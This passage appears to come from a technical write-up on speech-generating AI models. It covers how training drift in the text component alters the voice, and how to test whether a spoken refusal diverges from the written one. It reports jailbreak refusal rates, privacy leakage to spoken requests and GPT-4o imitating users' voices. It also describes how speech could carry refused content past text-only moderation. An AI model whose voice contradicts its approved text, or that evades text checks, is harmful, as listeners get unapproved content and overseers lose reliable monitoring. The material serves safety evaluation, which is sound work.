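The Talker's weights did not change in any of the three stages, but its speech did because its input changed. An audit that compared only those weights before and after training would miss the change in speech. Moshi had a similar problem when training on text made one of its voices less accurate, but Moshi shares a large network between text and speech. Duopra shows that the problem can still occur with separate networks if one takes the other's hidden states as input.

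Training the Thinker also affected speech by changing the Thinker's output. The repair can't reverse those changes because a projector can only change how the Talker voices that output. In one test, the original model made short listening sounds such as "mm-hm" about six times a minute. After fine-tuning, the Thinker stopped producing them, and neither reinforcement learning nor the repair brought them back. Other changes in timing were improvements. The share of real pauses in which the model wrongly started talking fell from 18.1% to 5.4%.

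Drift doesn't always lead to poor speech. Cui and colleagues finished training MiniCPM-o 4.5 with reinforcement learning on reasoning, instruction following and avoiding visual hallucinations, and they don't describe repairing the speech decoder afterwards. On SEED, the finished model had a character error rate of 0.86% in Chinese and a word error rate of 2.38% in English. They don't report the rates before reinforcement learning, so some drift may have occurred without doing much harm. The damage probably depends on how far the hidden states move and how well the speech decoder handles variation in its input.

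Developers can avoid this kind of drift by freezing the text model before training the speech decoder, as in LLaMA-Omni 2 and Freeze-Omni, or by giving the decoder only text. A similar mismatch can occur on the input side. *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026) examines models that learn new facts from text but answer spoken questions about them less reliably than written ones.

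### Could the repair restore an unwanted tone?

The repair pulls the conditioning back toward what it was before training. This suits Duopra because tool use gave no reason to change how the voice sounds. It could cause trouble after content training if the earlier conditioning carried a tone or tendency that the developers wanted to remove. This is an inference that Chen and colleagues did not test.

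Suppose the original Thinker tends to mock users who ask naive questions, and its hidden states lead the Talker to use a sneering tone. The developers train the Thinker on text preferences until it writes kind replies. This also changes its hidden states, and the voice may soften. If the developers then repair the projector using the original Thinker as the target, the Talker would receive the kind words with an approximation of the old conditioning, and the sneer could return. The repair would not change the text, so checking the text would not reveal the change in tone.

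Research on text models makes this more plausible. *MetaSteer* approximates the effect of DPO as a shift of the hidden state in one direction, the kind of change a projector can cancel most easily. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tests this idea on questions where a model should follow the supplied text. Without DPO, shifting the model's hidden states along an existing direction raised its success rate from 46.7% to 58.4%, while DPO raised it to 75.9%. The simple shift therefore reproduced 40% of DPO's gain. The rest must involve more complicated changes, which a projector might not be able to reverse.

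*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO against toxic text left a model still able to produce it. Training added an offset across the layers that bypassed the parts responsible, and the researchers could easily reactivate those parts. A repair that cancelled such an offset in the Talker's input would remove only the offset's effect on the voice. The Thinker stays fixed, so the repair would not make it write toxic text again.

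As with Qwen2.5-Omni, content training may help the voice follow a written refusal by bringing the hidden states into line with it. But the repair's target comes from the original Thinker, which may have favored "Sure" in the same context, so matching that target could bring back some of the disagreement between the hidden state and the written word.

Three things limit this risk. The Talker still receives the embedding of "Sorry", which the repair does not change. The original Thinker processes the refusal as it computes the target states, so after a few words those states probably reflect a refusal too. The Talker's training on matching recordings also makes it less likely to substitute other words. A change of tone therefore seems more likely than a change of words.

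Duopra could have been used to test this, because its refusal rate changed during training. On spoken requests from AdvBench, the rate rose from 65.6% in the original model to 88.4% after fine-tuning, and it was 87.1% in the finished model. No reward targeted refusals, so the rise may have come from the general dialogues in the fine-tuning data or from the model responding more often. The repair aligned the Talker's input with that of a model that refused less often, but Chen and colleagues don't compare how refusals sound with the original and repaired projectors. A more direct test would be to give the Talker each Thinker's hidden states for the same written refusal.

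Developers who want to keep a change in tone could train the projector to match recordings of approved replies, including refusals in a suitable tone, instead of the old model's conditioning. Unlike Chen and colleagues' loss, this would require audio and someone to judge it.

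## Testing whether the voice departs from the approved text

Duopra (Chen, Cheng and colleagues) showed that hidden states can change the words listeners hear in ordinary replies. It did not test refusals, where a changed word could matter most. Developers publish refusal scores for voice models, but most of these scores are based on the model's text, so they would stay the same even if the voice contradicted every refusal.

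### What a refusal score of 99% measures

Qwen Team reports that Qwen2.5-Omni refused 99.42% of AdvBench's harmful requests when they were given as speech, and that the Instruct version of Qwen3-Omni scored 99.3%. Both figures appear in tables of audio-to-text results, so they cover only the Thinker's text. Qwen Team tested the speech output separately for word errors, similarity to a target voice and naturalness, and those tests involved no refusals.

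The spoken requests come from *VoiceBench*, a set of tests for voice assistants. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) converted 520 AdvBench requests to speech with Google's text-to-speech service. They scored the written replies because some of the assistants they compared could not speak. A program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list, such as "Sorry, I cannot". A score of 99.42% corresponds to 517 refusals out of 520.

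This method can misclassify even the text. A reply that begins "Sorry, I cannot" and then gives the instructions counts as a refusal, while one that harmlessly changes the subject does not.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the language model DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. Its rules count a reply as unsafe if it contains any usable harmful content, even with a disclaimer. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge read the models' written replies or transcripts of their speech, so its scores can't show whether the two agreed.

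### Spoken requests and spoken replies

VoiceBench does compare text with speech, but only for the user's request. The table shows how often some of the models refused in writing.

| Model | Typed request | Spoken request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.46% | 11.35% |
| VITA | 95.19% | 26.73% |
| Mini-Omni | 86.35% | 37.12% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.88% | 57.50% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.73% | 96.73% |

LLaMA-Omni refused nearly all typed harmful requests but only about one in nine spoken ones. This failure is serious, but the written replies also failed to refuse, so it is not text-speech divergence, and a Talker that read the replies aloud perfectly would not fix it.

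The two problems affect different terms in the bound on harmful speech. Speaking a request instead of typing it can raise the probability that the model's text is harmful. Divergence raises the probability that the speech is harmful while the text is harmless. VoiceBench does not measure this second probability.

In newer models, speaking a request instead of typing it makes less difference to refusals. Wang, Liu and colleagues presented the same harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. In English, Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0%, 98.2% and 98.1% of them, respectively. Gemini-3-Pro refused spoken requests more often, at 92.1% for clean speech compared with 82.5% for text. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked in both forms. With single-message jailbreaks, Qwen3-Omni refused only 43.6% of typed requests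 and 44.2% of spoken ones.

Private information was an exception. When asked to repeat or process data such as passwords and card numbers, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the data in response to 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of requests in clean speech. The effect of speech also varies by model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi4 tended to give more toxic replies to spoken prompts and Qwen2 to written ones, though the differences were small.

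Some benchmarks examine the spoken reply. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) transcribes each reply three times with Whisper-large-v3, has GPT-4o mini score each transcript, and averages the scores. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese conversation, also compares a transcript of the speech with the written reply, because the two may differ in content. It measures their agreement as one minus the word or character error rate. This measure doesn't show whether an error changed a refusal into an acceptance.

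A test for divergence has to label the text and the speech of each reply and count the cases in which only the text refuses. Overall refusal rates can hide these cases. If a model refuses 950 of 1,000 requests in writing and 950 aloud, the same 950 replies could be refusals in both forms, or 20 could be refusals only in writing and another 20 only aloud.

### When GPT-4o imitated the user

In rare cases, GPT-4o has imitated the user's voice, which is the best-documented example of an assistant producing sound that nobody approved. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model on ideal replies in preset voices it had created with voice actors.

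OpenAI uses a classifier to block any voice other than the chosen preset while the model is generating audio. The test samples included other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt.

The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the test (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about four or five of every 100 alarms were false. OpenAI does not report how often the model imitated users, beyond calling the cases rare.

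OpenAI checks the words separately by transcribing both the user's speech and the model's and running its existing text moderation on the transcripts. It blocks output in certain high-severity categories, and other filters block music. OpenAI also found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made the model less safe.

The GPT-4o case doesn't show that a Talker can leak hidden states, because GPT-4o is not known to be a thinker-talker model. OpenAI describes it as one network for text, images and audio but has not disclosed the details of its architecture. The figures also date from 2024, and ChatGPT's voice feature has since moved to GPT-Live.

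### Swapping the hidden states behind a refusal

A direct test for leaks would keep the text of a refusal fixed and replace the hidden states that the Talker reads with it. Suppose the refusal is "Sorry, I can't help with that." The researcher gives the Thinker another request followed by the same refusal, instead of letting it choose its own words, and saves the hidden state at each token. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker's input then becomes

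$$u_k = P\big(e(t_k) + h'_k + a(s_{k-1})\big)$$

where $t_k$ is still the $k$-th token of the refusal, but $h'_k$ comes from the other conversation. Any consistent change in the speech must then come from the hidden states. The test needs several sources for them.

| Source of the hidden states | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Dangerous request, refusal | Measures normal behavior |
| Harmless request, same refusal | Shows whether the request affects the voice |
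| Dangerous request, complying reply | Shows whether the voice can follow the states against the text |
| Another harmless request, same refusal | Shows how much any swap disturbs the speech |

The harmless requests should be ones the model would also decline, such as "Please carry my sofa upstairs." After an ordinary question about soup, the hidden states would favor an answer over "Sorry". This mismatch between the states and the words might cause the voice to make more errors, which would hide the effect of removing the dangerous request.

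The researcher can pair the complying reply's states with the refusal's tokens by position and cut off any left over. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker also receives the prompt's embeddings and hidden states. When testing a harmless request, the researcher must replace these too, or the Talker will still receive those of the dangerous request.

The test needs a control because an unfamiliar combination of text and hidden states could itself disrupt the Talker's speech. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how models use tone in the speech they hear, shows how to check for this. Swapping hidden states at the first layer had almost no effect, so the changes from a later swap were not just a result of disturbing the network. At one later layer, swapping states at the answer position moved the output in one direction, and exchanging the two sources moved it in the opposite direction. Swapping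 states at every position also moved the output, but not always in the expected direction. A voice test could therefore start with a single position, such as the word "can't", before replacing the states for the whole reply.

The researcher could give the Thinker a harmless code word, such as "tangerine", instead of dangerous information, and instruct it not to reveal the word. If the written reply is a refusal and the voice says "tangerine", the word almost certainly came through the hidden states. An unusual word is also easier to recognize than a slight change in "can't".

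### Open models for the test

Qwen2.5-Omni and LLaMA-Omni 2 both allow the full test, since their weights are available and their speech decoders receive text embeddings together with hidden states. LLaMA-Omni 2 is simpler to use because its decoder doesn't receive the hidden states of the prompt.

MiniMind-O is even easier to inspect. Its code, weights and main training data are public, and it has only about 0.1 billion active parameters. According to the *MiniMind-O Technical Report*, one complete training run takes less than four hours on four consumer graphics cards. Researchers could therefore train a second version whose Talker reads only token embeddings and run the same test on both versions.

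However, MiniMind-O's Talker receives the text only through a hidden state from the middle of the Thinker. Replacing the states of a refusal with those of a complying reply would also replace the words, so the Talker would probably read out the complying reply. Swapping states between two conversations with the same refusal still works. The model also makes many speech errors, which averaged 15.3% of characters in short replies in one test. Its developer did not test its safety. A model this small would contain little dangerous knowledge, so it suits the code-word test better.

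Qwen3-Omni's Talker doesn't receive the reply's hidden states, so the researcher would replace the states for the user's speech instead. The two spoken requests should be in the same voice, so that a difference between speakers can't affect the output. The states for the user's speech can contain information that the reply leaves out. In VoxSafeBench, Qwen3-Omni recognized a child's voice 90.0% of the time when asked directly, but when children made requests unsuitable for a child, only 0.5% of its replies took their age into account.

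### What each result would mean

The Talker samples its audio tokens at random, so the researcher would need many recordings for each set of states. Two speech recognizers would transcribe them, and people would listen to every recording in which either transcript differed from the text.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All versions have similar errors | No sign of a leak under these conditions |
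| Tone or voice changes but the words match | The hidden states affect only the manner of speech |
| Every swap adds unrelated errors | Unfamiliar inputs disturb the Talker |
| Words from the request or code word appear | The Talker can voice information from the states |
| "Can't" becomes "can" mainly with complying states | The states can override the text |

If the voice leaks refused content only after researchers swap the hidden states of a complying reply into a written refusal, that would show that the Talker can depart from the text. It would not show how often this happens in normal use, where that combination never occurs. To estimate that rate, researchers have to record the voice's output for ordinary refusals with their own hidden states.

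Searches of arXiv found no study that ran this test on refusals, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest study, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, compared two projectors while keeping the text fixed. It varied how the Talker received the hidden states but not the request that produced them.

### How many recordings?

If the voice departs from the text with probability $p$ in each recording, the chance of finding no departures in $n$ independent recordings is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

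$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 recordings without a departure, the limit is therefore about 0.1%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit, so a service that gave a million spoken refusals a day could still have almost 1,000 departures a day. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 recordings without a departure.

AdvBench's 520 requests are too few for a strict test. Even if a model refused all of them in writing and one recording of each refusal matched its text, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The perfect recall of GPT-4o's voice classifier is similarly uncertain because OpenAI does not report how many deviations its test included. If there were 300, the classifier could still miss up to 1% of deviations.

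The calculation assumes that the recordings are independent and resemble real use. Recording each of ten refusals 300 times would produce 3,000 clips but reveal little about other requests. The limit also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a recording that causes a leak. If the listeners and recognizers catch only 90% of departures, the limit rises from 0.10% to about 0.11%.

Detecting a difference in departure rates between two sets of hidden states takes more data than setting a limit on the rate. If one set caused departures in 0.1% of recordings and the other in 0.2%, the researcher would need about 23,500 recordings from each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

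A researcher with access to the weights can use a more sensitive method that doesn't require waiting for a rare error. They can give the Talker a fixed recording of "Sure" and calculate how probable the recording's audio tokens are under each set of hidden states. Any exact recording is extremely improbable, so only the ratio between the two probabilities is useful. If the complying states made the recording 50 times as probable, that would show that they push the voice toward "Sure", even if the Talker still said "Sorry" in every sample.

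### False alarms and a missing "not"

Recognition errors can make a faithful voice appear to depart from its text. Suppose that a recognizer gets 2% of words wrong, that its errors are independent, and that each of the 3,000 refusals has eight words. The chance of at least one error in a transcript is

$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.15$$

The recognizer would flag about 450 recordings even if the voice read every refusal perfectly. A true departure rate of 0.1% would add only about three real flags.

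If the two recognizers made independent errors, they would flag about 830 recordings between them. Each eight-word refusal lasts about three seconds, so one person could listen to all of them in under an hour, not counting pauses. Checking only the recordings that both recognizers flagged would be faster but could miss real changes. Recognizers use context to predict likely words, so one might transcribe "I can't help" even when the voice says "I can help". Both could make the same mistake, so people should also listen to a random sample of the recordings that neither flagged.

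Different spellings of the same words also cause false alarms. In one of MiniMind-O's tests, the written reply gave the speed of light as "299,792,458", while a recognizer may have transcribed the number in words. The character error rate for that answer was 141%, even though the speech may have been correct. TELEVAL reduces this problem by converting the text and the transcript to the same format before comparing them.

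Real errors also differ in importance. Suppose one Talker drops the negation from 24 of the 3,000 refusals, and another mispronounces "sorry" in 240 of them. With 24,000 words in total, the first has a word error rate of 0.1% and the second 1%, even though the first has turned 24 refusals into offers to help and the second hasn't changed the meaning of any.

A better score would compare whether each reply refuses in text and in speech, and report changes from refusal to compliance separately from changes in the other direction. It should also distinguish an accidental "I can help with that" from spoken instructions, because the phrase alone contradicts the approved text but gives the user nothing dangerous to act on.

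### Checking the text before speech or the audio after it

Developers also have to decide where to check replies while the model is in use. They can check the text before the Talker reads it, check a transcript of the finished audio, or analyze the sound directly.

| Fault | Text check | Transcript check | Sound check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Thinker writes harmful content | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it if it assesses words |
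| The Talker changes the words | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it if it assesses words |
| The tone or voice is wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The audio contains music or noise | Misses it | Often misses it | Can catch it |

Checking the text is faster. In Qwen3-Omni, waiting for a 15-token sentence takes about 0.2 seconds. Speaking the same sentence takes about 3.75 seconds at four tokens a second. With one user, the model needs 0.47 seconds to generate each second of audio, so the wait before a check of the complete sentence would be

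$$3.75 \times 0.47 \approx 1.8 \text{ seconds}$$

That is about nine times as long as for the text, not counting the time for the check itself. With six users at once, the wait would be about 2.5 seconds.

Checking the audio in one-second pieces would cut the initial wait to about half a second. Because the model generates audio about twice as fast as it plays, each later piece could be ready before the previous one finished playing, if the check were fast enough. But each piece would contain only about three words, so a check might approve "Mix the two" before the next piece named the chemicals. Developers could also play the audio immediately and stop it when the check finds a problem, but by then the user would have heard part of the reply.

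This speed advantage depends on the model's design. Moshi produces text only as fast as it speaks, so checking a complete sentence of text already causes a delay of several seconds.

Transcript checks also need some tolerance for recognition errors. If a live system blocked every mismatch, a recognizer with a 2% word error rate would cause it to block about 64% of perfectly spoken 50-word replies. Moderating the transcript's content avoids most of these false alarms. Comparing the transcript's meaning with that of the approved text would also catch a dropped "not", but would take another model and more time.

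General audio models are not yet reliable enough to replace human listeners. In VoxSafeBench, seven model variants correctly judged only 46.9% of clips with unsafe background sounds, but 90.8% of harmless ones. When asked directly whether a speaker sounded angry or neutral, the best model was right 64.3% of the time. Human annotators identified emotion correctly in 91.2% of clips and unsafe backgrounds in 97.5%. The clips represented users and their surroundings, mostly with synthesized speech, so the models might do better or worse on a Talker's replies.

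How a recording was made can also affect an automatic judge's score. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that replacing one turn of a harmless conversation with synthetic speech raised the safety score by 0.014–0.031 for every judge tested. Researchers who compare two sets of hidden states should therefore produce all the recordings with the same Talker and settings.

Specialized systems may do better. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail against harmful sounds and risks that depend on the combination of voice and content. Such a system could detect when a harmless sentence is spoken in an imitated voice, which cannot be detected from the text alone.

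Developers can check all the text before it reaches the Talker, run a fast voice classifier during playback, and save slower recognizers and human listeners for test conversations before release. Those tests should include many refusals, because a random sample of everyday conversations would contain few.
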